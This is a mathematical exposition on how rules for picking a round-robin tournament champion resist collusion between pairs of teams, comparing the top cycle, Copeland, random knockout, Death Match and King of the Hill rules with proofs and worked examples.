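The case for the top cycle rule depends on the Pareto standard's assumption that a team will not throw a match if it gives up anything by doing so. Pennock and colleagues describe intermediate attitudes with a selfishness parameter λ. A team throws a match only if the pair's joint gain exceeds λ times what that team gives up. They prove that, for pairs, the Pareto standard is the limiting case of infinite λ, which Ding and colleagues call complete selfishness.

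The assumption that teams are selfish matters more as the top cycle grows. In a top cycle of 20 teams, each has a 5 per cent chance of winning. One of them may be able to make a partner undefeated by losing to it, raising the partner's chance from 5 to 100 per cent. A completely selfish team would refuse, but a pair that shared the prize would gain 90 percentage points. Schneider and colleagues showed that, in a tournament of n teams, such a pair can raise its combined chance of winning by as much as 1 − 2/n.

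A theorem about voters seems to support the top cycle more strongly, but it does not apply to teams. *Characterizing the top cycle via strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2023) considers voting methods that choose a set of winners using only the margins in head-to-head contests between candidates. It proves that the top cycle is the only such method that meets three conditions: no voter can profit by misreporting a ranking, every set of candidates wins in some election, and copying the whole electorate leaves the winners unchanged. A lie counts as profitable if the voter prefers every candidate it adds to all the honest winners, and prefers all the new winners to every candidate it removes. The top cycle also resists groups of voters who lie together. The proof relies on voters being unable to strengthen a candidate against one they like less by lying, because an honest ranking already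 gives the preferred candidate full support. Colluding teams can strengthen the team they want to win, as D does when it deliberately loses to A, which it would otherwise have beaten.

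## The case that no Condorcet-consistent rule is safe from collusion

When D throws its match to A under the top cycle rule, D's chance of winning the title falls from 1/4 to 0, but the chance that one of the two wins it rises from 1/2 to 1. The case for the top cycle rests on D's loss. The central result of the opposing case is that, under every Condorcet-consistent rule, some pair in some tournament can raise its combined chance of winning by fixing its match. This includes every rule that chooses from the top cycle, because all such rules are Condorcet-consistent.

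### Three teams in a circle

Altman and colleagues proved that with three or more teams, no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule is immune to two teams fixing the match between them. The pair succeeds if neither team would have been champion and reversing the result of their match makes one of them champion.

The proof uses one tournament, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, Z beats X, and all three beat every other team. The matches among the other teams can go any way. X, Y and Z each lose only once, to another of the three. So if the winner of any match among the three throws it, the opponent beats every other team.

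A deterministic rule picks one winner, so at least two of X, Y and Z do not win. Suppose X and Y do not. X beat Y, but if X throws that match, Y is undefeated and a Condorcet-consistent rule must pick Y, so the pair gains the title by colluding. Because the cycle is symmetric, the same argument works for the other two pairs.

The proof uses only four tournaments: the circle, and the three that result from reversing one of its matches. Condorcet consistency determines the champion in those three, so the organisers can choose only the circle's champion. Whichever team they choose, the other two can fix their match so that one of them wins the title. Tie-breaks or extra credit for beating strong opponents cannot rescue a deterministic rule, because the proof does not depend on what the rule does in any other tournament. With only two teams, a rule that crowns the winner of their match avoids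 the problem, because the champion is always one of the pair.

Altman and colleagues conclude that any "reasonable" way of picking a winner from a sports tournament is open to match fixing. That is correct, but it is a worst-case result. The theorem proves that a vulnerable tournament exists but does not show how often one occurs. In 40 of the 1,024 possible five-team tournaments, three teams beat one another in a circle and each beats both of the remaining teams. Schneider and colleagues say such circles are far from pathological and occur at the highest levels of professional sport, citing an article about tennis.

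A pair can create a Condorcet winner whenever some team has exactly one loss and the team that beat it is willing to throw the match. Tournaments with a one-loss team are more common than tournaments with the circle. Of the 704 five-team tournaments without a Condorcet winner, 680 contain a team with exactly one loss. The proportion falls quickly as the number of teams grows, and with ten teams fewer than 18 per cent of possible tournaments contain one. Real leagues probably have such a team more often, for the same reason that they more often have an undefeated champion.

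### Rules that use chance

Altman and Kleinberg showed that drawing lots does not let a Condorcet-consistent rule meet the strong standard either, and the same circle proves it.

Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the rule gives the three teams in the circle. X and Y can make Y undefeated, which would bring their joint probability to 1, so the strong standard requires x + y = 1 before any fixing. Y and Z can make Z undefeated, so y + z = 1. Z and X can make X undefeated, so z + x = 1. Adding the three equations and dividing by 2 gives x + y + z = 3/2. Since these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, no Condorcet-consistent rule meets the strong standard.

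In the five-team example, the same method gave equations that had a solution, with A as champion with certainty. Only two thrown matches create an undefeated team there, while three do in the circle, and together those three require winning probabilities that sum to more than 1.

### A gain of at least one third

Because every Condorcet-consistent rule lets some pair gain by colluding, Schneider and colleagues asked how small a rule can keep the largest gain. They measured that gain by the rule's additive bound α, the most by which a pair can ever raise its joint winning probability.

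If a rule has additive bound α, no pair in the circle can be more than α short of certainty, because any pair can reach certainty by fixing its match. That gives three inequalities:

- x + y ≥ 1 − α
- y + z ≥ 1 − α
- z + x ≥ 1 − α

Adding them gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ 3(1 − α). The left side is at most 2, so 1 − α is at most 2/3, and α is at least 1/3.

The three pairs in the circle have an average combined chance of 2/3 of winning the title, so at least one pair has 2/3 or less and can gain 1/3 or more by colluding. A rule can do no better here than to give the three teams equal chances. If it gave them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the two weaker teams would have a combined chance of 1/2 and could gain 1/2. A deterministic rule gives one team the title for certain, so the other two can raise their combined chance from 0 to 1. Adding teams that lose to X, Y and Z changes none of these sums, so the minimum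 gain of 1/3 applies to any field of three or more teams. Several rules, including a knockout with a random draw, limit every pair's gain to 1/3.

The circle also limits how well Condorcet-consistent rules can do on two other measures of manipulation. Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, propose measuring gains as multiples, and show that under any Condorcet-consistent rule some pair can multiply its joint winning probability by at least 3/2, as when it rises from 2/3 to 1. Ding and colleagues use the same circle to show that no such rule deters every pair if the selfishness parameter λ is below 1. With equal chances, the team that throws the match gives up 1/3 and the pair gains 1/3, so the team will agree if it asks for less than a one-for-one return. With unequal chances, at least one pair gains more than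 the throwing team gives up.

Schneider and colleagues use α as a guide to how hard match fixing is to deter, because a larger joint gain makes a bribe or a favour between teammates more worthwhile. If the title is worth 300,000, a gain of 1/3 in a pair's joint chance of winning is worth 100,000 to them on average, and the expected loss from being caught has to exceed that. The paper adds that even the best Condorcet-consistent rule might need heavy punishments, because an Olympic gold medal can make a career and penalties may have to be roughly on that scale.

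### Superman and kryptonite

Requiring the champion to come from the top cycle does not lower the floor of 1/3. In the circle tournament, the top cycle, the uncovered set, the Banks set and the set of teams with the most wins all consist of X, Y and Z. Under any of these stricter requirements, the organisers still have only x, y and z to choose, and the three inequalities still apply.

The top cycle rule gives X, Y and Z a third each, so no rule does better in this tournament. But the top cycle rule does much worse when the top cycle is large. Schneider and colleagues show this with what they call the superman-kryptonite tournament. Team 1, the superman, beats everyone except team n, the kryptonite, which loses to everyone else. Among the other teams, the lower-numbered team wins. In the five-team example, A, B, C and D form a small version of this tournament, with A as the superman and D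 as the kryptonite.

With eight teams, the wins are as follows.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Team 1 beats every team except team 8. If team 8 throws their match, team 1 is undefeated and every Condorcet-consistent rule must choose it as the winner. The pair's gain is therefore 1 minus their combined probability of winning beforehand, and only that probability depends on the rule.

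Suppose team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on down to team 8, which beats team 1. Every team has a chain of wins to every other, so all eight are in the top cycle, and the top cycle rule gives each a 1/8 chance of winning. The colluding pair's combined chance is 1/4, and collusion raises it by 3/4, to 1. With n teams, the pair starts at 2/n and gains 1 − 2/n. No two members of a top cycle can gain more, because their combined chance is always at least 2/n.

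The iterative Condorcet rule removes teams at random until one of those left has beaten all the others. No team has done so while team 1, team 8 and at least one other team remain, because team 1 has lost to team 8, team 8 has lost to the others, and the others have lost to team 1. The result depends on whether team 1 or team 8 is removed first.

- If the other six teams all go before either of them, team 8 wins, because it beat team 1. The chance that a given two of the eight teams are the last two left is 1/28.
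- Otherwise, with probability 27/28, one of the pair goes while others remain. Half the time it is team 8, which leaves team 1 undefeated. Team 1's chance is therefore 27/56.
- In the remaining cases team 1 goes first, and the lowest-numbered team still present wins.

The pair holds 27/56 + 2/56 = 29/56, and gains 27/56, or about 0.482.

In the voting caterpillar, the teams come on in random order, and each newcomer plays the winner so far. Team 1 can lose only to team 8. If team 8 comes on after team 1, they meet and team 8 wins. If team 8 comes on first, another team knocks it out before team 1 arrives, unless the order begins with team 8 and then team 1, which has probability 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/56. Team 1 therefore wins the title with probability 1/2 − 1/56 = 27/56. Team 8 wins only if it comes on last, because it loses to every team except team 1, so its probability is 1/8, or 7/56. The pair's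 combined probability is 34/56. If team 8 throws its match to team 1, team 1 is certain to win the title, so the pair gains 22/56, or about 0.393.

Under the Copeland rule, teams 1 and 2 tie on six wins. If the organisers draw lots, team 1 wins the tournament with probability 1/2 and team 8 has no chance, so the joint chance of teams 1 and 8 rises by 1/2.

| Rule | Team 1's chance | Team 8's chance | Pair's joint chance | Gain if team 8 throws the match |
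|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Iterative Condorcet | 0.482 | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.482 |
| Voting caterpillar | 0.482 | 0.125 | 0.607 | 0.393 |
| Copeland, ties by lot | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The caterpillar figure differs slightly from the one in Schneider and colleagues' theorem, which states that the gain for n teams is at least 1/2 − (n − 3)/(n(n − 1)), or 0.411 for eight teams. Their own proof, like the calculation above, gives n − 2 in place of n − 3. The four-team case shows that n − 2 is correct. Under the caterpillar, A has a 5/12 chance of winning and D has 1/4, so together they have 2/3 and gain 1/3 by colluding. The formula gives 1/3 with n − 2 but 5/12 with n − 3.

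As the number of teams grows, the gain in this tournament approaches 1 under the top cycle rule and 1/2 under the iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar. With 20 teams, the gains are 0.90, 0.497 and 0.453 respectively. For the last two rules, these are the gains of one pair in one tournament, and a pair might gain more in a different tournament.

### The Copeland rule in a level field

The Copeland rule looks no worse than its rivals on the superman and kryptonite tournament, but its worst cases arise when every team has the same number of wins.

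Seven teams, numbered clockwise, sit around a table. Each beats the next three clockwise and loses to the other three, so every team has three wins. If team 1 throws its match to team 2, team 2 has four wins and nobody else has more than three, so team 2 wins the title outright. With ties for most wins broken by lot, the pair's joint chance of winning rises from 2/7 to 1.

Other ways of breaking the tie among the seven level teams don't help. Each team belongs to two of the seven pairs of neighbours around the table, so the pairs' joint chances of winning add up to 2, and at least one pair has 2/7 or less. The first team of that pair beat the second, and can throw the match to make the second team sole leader. This raises the pair's joint chance by at least 5/7.

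Schneider and colleagues give this argument for any odd number of teams, where the gain is at least 1 − 2/n. For an even number, they add one team that loses to everybody, which gives a gain of at least 1 − 2/(n − 1), or about 0.89 in a league of 20. The gain cannot exceed 1 under any rule, so the most common way of deciding a round robin is close to the worst possible on this measure.

Under the top cycle rule, by contrast, teams 1 and 2 gain nothing by colluding in the seven-team tournament. After team 1 throws its match to team 2, all seven teams are still in the top cycle and each still has a 1/7 chance of winning. The Copeland rule is most vulnerable to collusion when all teams have equal records, because a single extra win then decides the title, whereas the top cycle rule is most vulnerable when one team is a single result away from a perfect record.

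### Letting an outsider in

All the match fixes so far produce an outright champion, but under the top cycle rule a pair can also gain without producing one. In the five-team example, A can bring E into the top cycle by deliberately losing to E. This lowers A's own chance of winning the tournament from 1/4 to 1/5 but raises the pair's combined chance from 1/4 to 2/5, a gain of 0.15.

The same calculation applies to any top cycle of c teams, provided that no other outsider beats the newcomer and so enters the cycle too. The pair's joint chance rises from 1/c to 2/(c + 1). The gain is largest, at 1/6, when the top cycle has three members, so this fix always helps the pair far less than colluding can help superman and kryptonite.

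This manipulation nonetheless gains the pair more relative to what the losing team gives up. When A throws its match to E, A gives up 0.05 and the pair gains 0.15, three times as much. When D throws its match to A and makes A undefeated, D gives up 0.25 and the pair gains 0.50, twice as much. If every team had a selfishness λ of 2.5, D would refuse to throw its match to A, but A would agree to throw its match to E.

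This weakness arises because the top cycle rule gives every member of the cycle an equal chance, so a pair profits by having two members in it instead of one. The pair need not profit under other rules that choose from the top cycle. Under the iterative Condorcet rule, A's loss to E would cut the pair's joint chance from 5/12 to 3/10. Under the Copeland rule, it would leave B as sole leader and cut their joint chance from 1/2 to 0. A better division of the probability within the top cycle can therefore remove the gain from this fix, but no division can remove the gain of 1/3 in the circle.

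### What the kryptonite team gives up

Defenders of the top cycle rule can accept every figure in the superman-kryptonite table and still deny that the teams would fix the match. Team 8 would give up its own 1/8 chance of the title, and A would also be worse off if it helped E. Neither fix therefore counts as a manipulation under the Pareto standard. The iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar also meet this standard against pairs.

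Schneider and colleagues still count the fix as a manipulation, whatever the reason for throwing the match. The two competitors might be teammates, or one might have paid the other. On their account, the opportunity exists as long as one gains more than the other loses.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether a team would give up its own chance of winning to help a partner. Neither side's theorems can settle this, because each side starts from an assumption about what teams want.

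The size of the sacrifice also matters, and it varies by rule. In the eight-team tournament, the pair gains 6 times what team 8 gives up under the top cycle rule, 3.1 times under the caterpillar and 13.5 times under the iterative Condorcet rule. The joint gain is smaller under the iterative Condorcet rule than under the top cycle rule, but the team that throws the match sacrifices much less. With 20 teams, the kryptonite team's chance of winning under the iterative Condorcet rule is 1 in 190, and giving that up raises the pair's joint chance by almost 1/2. Unless it feared punishment or disgrace, only a very selfish team would refuse.

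Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang say the problem arises because many rules give too little weight to whom a team has beaten. Under these rules, a weak team that beats the best team in the field (the "kryptonite" team) gains almost nothing from the win, so it loses almost nothing by giving it up. A rule that valued the win more highly would give the team more reason to keep it.

Under the Copeland rule, team 8 has no chance of winning the tournament, so it loses nothing by throwing the match, even if it is completely selfish. The same is true of the team that throws the match in every successful fix under a deterministic rule, so Altman and colleagues' theorem holds even if no team would make a sacrifice for another.

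## Keeping Condorcet consistency and limiting what collusion can gain

No Condorcet-consistent rule can stop every pair from gaining by fixing their match, so a designer has to weaken one of the two requirements. Altman and Kleinberg relaxed Condorcet consistency, while Schneider and colleagues kept it in full and asked how small the gain from collusion can be.

Much of the later work has followed them. Schvartzman and colleagues take the same view of undefeated teams, and Mikšaník and colleagues call it "unimaginable" to deny one the title. The choice also makes sense because organisers can investigate, fine and ban teams that manipulate a slightly manipulable rule, but they have no comparable remedy if the rule itself denies the title to a team that beat everyone.

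### The additive bound

The additive bound α of a rule is the most by which any pair of teams can raise its joint probability of winning by fixing the match between them, so a larger α makes a fix more tempting. Teams can have a motive to collude even without a bribe. Ding and Weinberg (2021), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, give the example of two eSports teams whose shared sponsor wants the prize money and does not mind which of them wins it.

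The penalty needed to deter a pair also depends on how often officials catch a fix. If the title is worth 300,000 and they catch one fix in ten, a rule with α = 1/3 needs a penalty of 1,000,000, while the Copeland rule in a league of 20 needs about 2,700,000. Besides fines, Schneider and colleagues count the difficulty of arranging a fix and the shame of taking part as deterrents, and these too are more likely to be enough when the gain is small.

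α describes the worst case, so an organiser can't use it to predict how often pairs will be able to gain, or how much they will gain in a typical event. Its advantage is that the guarantee holds whatever the results are.

### A knockout with a random draw

Schneider and colleagues recommend the familiar random single-elimination bracket, in which the organisers place the teams at random. If the number of teams is not a power of two, the organisers first add byes, which are dummy teams that lose to every real team. The five-team example needs three byes to fill eight places.

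This rule picks a champion from the round-robin results, with no further matches. The organisers could also play only the knockout, which takes 7 matches for eight teams, compared with 28 for the round robin.

The rule is Condorcet-consistent because an undefeated team wins every match wherever the draw puts it. It is also monotone because, in any given bracket, throwing a match either has no effect, if the match is never played, or eliminates the team. Throwing a match therefore cannot win the team a title it would otherwise have missed.

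Schneider and colleagues proved that no pair can gain more than 1/3 under this rule, which is the smallest additive bound a Condorcet-consistent rule can have.

### Why a fix helps in at most a third of brackets

Suppose i and j consider fixing their match. Once the bracket is known, the table of results determines the champion, so in any one bracket the fix can raise the pair's joint probability of winning the tournament by at most 1. To limit their overall gain to 1/3, it is therefore enough to show that the fix can help in at most a third of all brackets. The proof does this by matching each bracket in which the fix might help with two in which it cannot.

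The fix matters only if i and j meet while the competition still includes a splitter, meaning another team that beats one of them and loses to the other. If no splitter is left, i and j would do equally well against everyone remaining, so the fix changes only which partner goes through.

We call a bracket exposed if i and j meet in some round that at least one splitter has also reached, and safe otherwise. The fix does not change the pair's joint chance of winning in a safe bracket.

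In an exposed bracket, each team in the round where i and j meet has come through its own block of places, which has one place in the first round, two in the second, four in the third and so on. Swapping two blocks doesn't change earlier results, so the same teams reach this round, but it changes whom they meet. There are always two different swaps that each produce a safe bracket, and which two depends on the splitters in the round.

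- **There is one splitter, w.** Suppose it beats i and loses to j. Swapping the blocks of j and w makes w play i, which goes out. Swapping the blocks of i and w makes w play j instead, so w goes out and no splitter is left.
- **Two or more splitters beat the same team, say i.** Pick two of them by some fixed order, such as alphabetically. Swapping j's block with the block of either one brings that splitter in against i, which goes out.
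- **There are exactly two splitters, w beating i and x beating j.** Swapping the blocks of j and w makes w knock out i. Swapping the blocks of i and x makes x knock out j. If w and x were due to play each other, these two swaps would produce the same matches, so the second swap has to change. Swapping the blocks of j and x makes i play x and j play w, and both splitters go out.

After any of these swaps, i and j do not meet in that round, and by the end of it either one of them has been eliminated or no splitters remain, so the new bracket is safe.

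The last step is to check that the matching never uses a safe bracket twice. One can work out the original bracket from the safe bracket that a swap produced. The swap happened in the first round after which the fix can no longer matter. The teams that reached that round determine which of the three cases applies, and the opponents of i and j determine which swap was made. Reversing that swap restores the exposed bracket, so two exposed brackets never lead to the same safe bracket by the same swap.

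The two swaps also lead to different brackets. With one splitter, w plays i after one swap and j after the other. With two splitters that beat i, a different one plays i after each swap. In the third case, i plays w after the first swap but never after the second. Each exposed bracket therefore has two safe brackets that it shares with no other exposed bracket, so exposed brackets make up at most a third of the total.

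The top four teams of the five-team example give the smallest case of the argument. Suppose D is considering throwing its match to A in a knockout among these four teams. B and C both beat D and lost to A, so they are splitters. The first round can be paired in three ways.

| First round | Honest champion | Champion if D throws its match to A |
|---|---|---|
| A–D, B–C (exposed) | B | A |
| B–D, A–C (safe) | A | A |
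| C–D, A–B (safe) | A | A |

The fix raises the pair's joint chance from 2/3 to 1, which is the most the theorem allows.

Schneider and colleagues introduced the idea of swapping blocks, but their two swaps do not quite work. They let k be the last team that would beat j on j's route to the title. The first swap exchanges the blocks of i and k. The second exchanges the blocks of j and k and then makes smaller exchanges inside them. They conclude that the two swaps can never give the same bracket, but they overlook that k may differ from one bracket to the next.

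In an eight-team counterexample, j beats i and b; i beats p; p beats j, b and q; q beats j, x and y; and y beats z. One exposed bracket has i–p and j–b in one half, and q–x and y–z in the other. Another has p–b and q–x in one half, and j–i and y–z in the other. Applying the second swap to the first bracket or the first swap to the second bracket gives i–b and q–x in one half, and j–p and y–z in the other.

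The theorem itself is correct. Ding and Weinberg proved it differently, by counting round by round, and the swaps above are one way to carry out their count.

### Death Match

Ding and Weinberg consider a single round in which i, j and at least one splitter remain. Let b be the probability that i and j meet in that round. Let g be the probability that they do not meet but the round eliminates one of them or the last splitter, after which a match between them can no longer matter. If neither happens, the same analysis applies to the next round with fewer teams. The probability that i and j ever meet while a splitter remains is therefore at most b/(b + g), provided the same ratio holds in every round. In a knockout round with m places, b is 1/(m − 1) and g is at least twice that, so the bound is 1/3.

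They used the same method on a new rule, Randomized Death Match. The rule draws two of the remaining teams at random, eliminates the loser of their match, and repeats until one team is left. It is Condorcet-consistent because no team can eliminate an undefeated team. It is monotone because, for any fixed sequence of draws, winning an extra match never causes a team to be eliminated sooner.

The count is simpler than for the knockout because each round has only one match. With m teams left, there are m(m − 1)/2 equally likely matches, and only one is i against j. After at least two of the others, i and j can no longer gain by colluding. If there is one splitter, these are the splitter against i and the splitter against j. If there are more, they include each splitter's match against the partner it beats, which knocks that partner out. So g is at least 2b, and no pair can gain more than 1/3.

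Death Match is much like the voting caterpillar, except that it draws a new pair of teams each round instead of keeping the winner on for the next match. Ding and Weinberg point out that this difference is enough to give Death Match a bound of 1/3 while the caterpillar does worse. In the superman-kryptonite tournament, once team 1 enters the caterpillar it stays on until team 8 arrives, so the other teams have no chance to knock out team 8 first, whereas in Death Match they can do so in any round.

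Ding and colleagues (a different Ding) have since proved a multiplicative bound for Death Match that implies the additive bound of 1/3. Mikšaník and colleagues showed that another rule, SignificantOnly, also achieves the 1/3 bound against pairs. When a tournament is close to having a Condorcet winner, SignificantOnly gives most of the probability to a few teams that matter for creating one and divides the rest equally.

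### A knockout can crown a covered team

The main objection to the knockout is that a lucky draw can let a team win even if it is covered, meaning that some rival would beat both it and every team it would beat.

Schvartzman and colleagues give an example with eight teams, here called P to W. P beats only Q, R and T. W beats P, Q, R and T, so W covers P. R beats S, and T beats both U and V. Suppose the draw is as follows.

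| Round | Matches and winners |
|---|---|
| First round | P beats Q, R beats S, T beats U, V beats W |
| Semi-finals | P beats R, T beats V |
| Final | P beats T |

W loses its first match to V, one of the three teams that beat it. V also beats P, but T eliminates V before V and P can meet. P wins the title because it plays only the three teams it can beat.

In the five-team example, where B covers C, a draw with three byes still lets C win 4 times in 105.

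A knockout can also eliminate a good team early. Schvartzman and colleagues mention Spain, which lost its opening match to Switzerland at the 2010 World Cup but went on to win the tournament. Switzerland did not get past the group stage. In a knockout, that opening loss would have eliminated Spain.

Pennock and colleagues found that adding teams that lose to everyone can change the other teams' chances in a knockout. With only A, B, C and D in the draw, D cannot win the title. When E joins, the draw also needs three byes, and D's chance rises to 12/105 because it may get an easy first round. In Death Match, adding such a team does not change the other teams' chances, because its matches never eliminate anyone else.

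But Death Match can still choose a covered team. In the five-team example, C wins if the rule draws A and B, then A and D, then C and D.

### King of the Hill

Schvartzman and colleagues answered the objection with a rule they call Randomized King of the Hill. If one team has beaten every other remaining team, it wins. Otherwise, the rule picks a remaining team at random, removes it and every team it beat, and repeats.

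In the five-team example, drawing E removes only E and changes nothing else. The result depends on the first draw among the other four.

- If the draw is A, then B, C and E go with it and D wins.
- If the draw is B, then C, D and E go with it and A wins.
- If the draw is C, then D and E go with it. This leaves A and B, and A wins because it beat B.
- If the draw is D, then A and E go with it. This leaves B and C, and B wins.

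A therefore wins with probability 1/2, and B and D with probability 1/4 each. C cannot win.

A covered team can never win under this rule. Suppose u covers v, meaning that u beat v and every team that v beat. While u remains, v is not undefeated, so v can win only after u is removed. But any draw that removes u also removes v. If u is drawn, v is removed because it lost to u. If another team that beat u is drawn, that team must also have beaten v, because if v had beaten it, u would have too.

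The possible champions are exactly the members of the Banks set. A team is in this set if it can head a list in which each team beats every team below it and no team outside the list beats all the teams on it.

Every champion is in the Banks set, which can be shown by listing the drawn teams in order, with the first at the bottom and the champion on top. Each team beats those below it, since otherwise an earlier draw would have removed it. Every team not on the list lost either to a drawn team, which removed it, or to the champion at the end, so no team off the list beats every team on it.

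Conversely, suppose v heads such a list. The rule may happen to draw the listed teams from the bottom up. None of these draws removes a team higher on the list, and every team outside the list loses to some team on it, so v is the last team left. The rule cannot stop early with a different champion, because that champion would have to beat every team on the list.

Deciding whether a given team belongs to the Banks set is hard, so organisers of a very large event might find it easy to draw a champion but be unable to publish the odds.

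### Why King of the Hill also limits the gain to 1/3

Suppose that v beat u and is considering throwing the match. Let S be the group containing u, v and every team that beat at least one of them. Drawing a team outside S removes neither u nor v, so the result of their match has no effect until a team in S is drawn. That team is equally likely to be any member of S still in the competition.

If u and v are the only members of S left, they have both beaten everyone else who remains, and the winner of their match takes the title. Fixing that match changes which of them wins but not their combined chance of winning the title. If at least three members of S are left, there are three possibilities.

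- **The draw is some other member of S.** That team removes u, v or both, and the result of their match never comes into play.
- **The draw is u.** The fix cannot help. Without it, v survives because it beat u. With it, u removes v too, unless u has now beaten everyone left and wins the title. In that last case v would have won anyway if they had played honestly.
- **The draw is v.** The fix can help, because u survives a draw that would otherwise have removed it.

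The pair can gain from fixing their match only in the last case. Its probability, one divided by the number of members of S that remain, is at most 1/3. This holds for every sequence of earlier draws, so the pair's overall gain is at most 1/3.

### The odds matter more than the set

The table gives each team's chance of winning the five-team example under the three rules.

| Team | Random knockout | Death Match | King of the Hill |
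|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.552 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.295 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0 |
| D | 0.114 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D together | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

If D throws its match to A, A is certain to win. The pair gains 1/3 under the first two rules, 1/4 under King of the Hill, and 1/2 under the top cycle rule.

King of the Hill applies the strictest standard of the three to its champions, and its additive bound is no worse. An organiser can therefore raise the standard from Condorcet consistency to the Banks set without weakening the worst-case guarantee against pairs. A stricter standard gives no protection by itself, since the Copeland rule also never crowns a covered team and its additive bound is close to 1 in a large field.

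Death Match and the top cycle rule show this even more clearly, because they have exactly the same possible champions. Every member of the top cycle can win a Death Match, since it has a chain of wins to each rival and the draws may eliminate the rivals at the far ends of the chains first. No other team can win, because the last remaining member of the top cycle cannot lose to a team outside it. Yet a pair can gain as much as 1 − 2/n under the top cycle rule and never more than 1/3 under Death Match. The difference comes entirely from how the two rules divide the probability of winning among the same teams.

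Suppose team i has lost only to team j. If j throws their match, i becomes undefeated and a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose i. A rule with α ≤ 1/3 must therefore already give the two teams a joint probability of at least 2/3. The top cycle rule can give them as little as 2/n, because it treats a team that is one result away from a perfect record like any other member of the cycle. Narrowing the set of permitted winners would help only if it concentrated the probability on teams such as i and j.

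### Back to superman and kryptonite

In the eight-team superman-kryptonite tournament, a pair can gain much less under these rules than the 0.75 it could gain under the top cycle rule. Team 1 has lost only to team 8, which has lost to every other team.

In a random knockout, team 8 has no chance of the title, because it would need three wins and can beat only team 1. Team 1 wins unless it meets team 8 in the first round. It has seven possible first opponents, so its chance is 6/7. (Pennock and colleagues give the chance as 1 − 1/n, which would be 7/8, but a team cannot draw itself.)

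In Death Match, team 8 wins only if it avoids the draw until two teams are left. With m teams remaining, it avoids the draw with probability (m − 2)/m, and the product of these probabilities from m = 8 down to m = 3 is 1/28. Team 1 is eliminated only if a draw pairs it with team 8, which happens with probability 2/8. Team 1's chance of winning is therefore 3/4.

In this example, the first draw in King of the Hill determines the winner. If team 1 is drawn, only team 8 remains, so team 8 wins. If team 8 is drawn, team 1 is also removed and team 2 wins. Any other draw removes team 8 and leaves team 1 undefeated among the remaining teams, so team 1 wins. So teams 1 and 8 both fail to win only if team 8 is drawn first, which has probability 1/8.

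| Rule | Team 1's chance | Team 8's chance | Pair's gain from a fix | Pair's gain in the three-team circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random knockout | 6/7 | 0 | 1/7 (0.143) | 1/3 |
| Death Match | 3/4 | 1/28 | 3/14 (0.214) | 1/3 |
| King of the Hill | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/3 |

The gains also shrink as the field grows, because more opponents can knock out the kryptonite team before it meets superman. With 16 teams they are 1/15, 7/60 and 1/16. Under the iterative Condorcet rule and the caterpillar, the gain instead rises towards 1/2 as teams are added.

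The circle is worse for all three rules because no other team in it can intervene. Each rule gives the three teams an equal chance of winning, which is the best any Condorcet-consistent rule can do.

The additive bound does not count what the throwing team gives up, which varies between the rules in the table. In the knockout, team 8 has no chance of the title, so it could agree to the fix even if it were completely selfish. In King of the Hill, it would give up a 1/8 chance of the title to raise the pair's combined chance by 1/8.

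### Late draws and heavy penalties

Schneider and colleagues draw two pieces of practical advice from their theorem. One is to publish the bracket of a knockout as late as possible. The bound of 1/3 is an average over all possible draws, so it holds only while the teams don't know the draw. Once they know it, a pair may be able to gain more. In the four-team knockout, A and D can raise their joint chance of winning the title by 1/3 if they agree on a fix before the draw. If they learn that they will meet in the first round, they can raise it from 0 to 1.

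A late draw helps because match-fixing takes time to arrange. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes planning harder for athletes and fans and may reduce ticket sales. They suggest that it is most practical for events such as Olympic taekwondo, which holds a whole competition in one venue on one day. After the 1982 World Cup, football adopted a similar remedy by playing the last two matches in each group at the same time, so that teams know less when they decide how hard to try.

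Organisers could go further and draw each round only after the previous one has finished, as some football cups do. No pair could then know in advance that it would meet in the semi-final, for example. Ding and Weinberg observe that a fresh random draw in every round gives each team the same chance of winning the title as a random bracket fixed at the start, so the additive bound stays at 1/3.

Organisers should also expect to need heavy penalties even under the best possible rule. If they have already published the bracket, a pair can gain three times as much by colluding, so the penalty has to triple too.

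## Keeping full resistance to collusion and weakening Condorcet consistency

Altman and Kleinberg instead kept full resistance to collusion and asked how high a probability of winning a rule can still guarantee an undefeated team. That probability must be below 1, because no Condorcet-consistent rule fully resists collusion.

### Crowning the winner of one random match

The simplest fully resistant rule draws two teams at random and gives the title to the winner of their match. This is equivalent to the win-share rule. The draw is equally likely to pick any of the n(n−1)/2 matches, so each win adds 2/(n(n−1)) to the winner's chance of the title. The rule is therefore monotone, and no group of any size can gain by colluding.

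The drawback is that an undefeated team takes the title with probability only 2/n, because it has n−1 of the n(n−1)/2 wins. In an eight-team event, its chance is 7/28, or 1/4, while a team that lost only to the undefeated team has a chance of 6/28. In a league of 20, the undefeated team's chance is 1/10.

### Why no rule does better against three colluders

Altman and Kleinberg proved that a rule resistant to collusion by groups of three cannot guarantee an undefeated team more than a 2/n chance of winning. The proof assumes that the rule ignores the teams' names. Organisers can make any rule do this by shuffling the names first, which weakens neither its resistance to collusion nor its guarantee.

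Number the teams so that the lower number wins every match, and write p₁, p₂ and so on for their chances of the title. Take any three neighbours, such as teams 4, 5 and 6. If team 4 throws its match to team 6, the three beat each other in a circle. Every other team either beat all three or lost to all three, so only their names distinguish them, and the rule must give each the same chance, q. Two equations follow:

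- Teams 4 and 6 can make this fix as a pair, so their joint chance cannot change, and p₄ + p₆ = 2q.
- All three teams can also make it as a trio, so p₄ + p₅ + p₆ = 3q.

Subtracting the first from the second gives p₅ = q, which puts p₅ halfway between p₄ and p₆. The same is true of any three consecutive teams, so the chances fall in equal steps from team 1 to team n and add up to n(p₁ + pₙ)/2. This total cannot exceed 1 and pₙ cannot be negative, so p₁ is at most 2/n.

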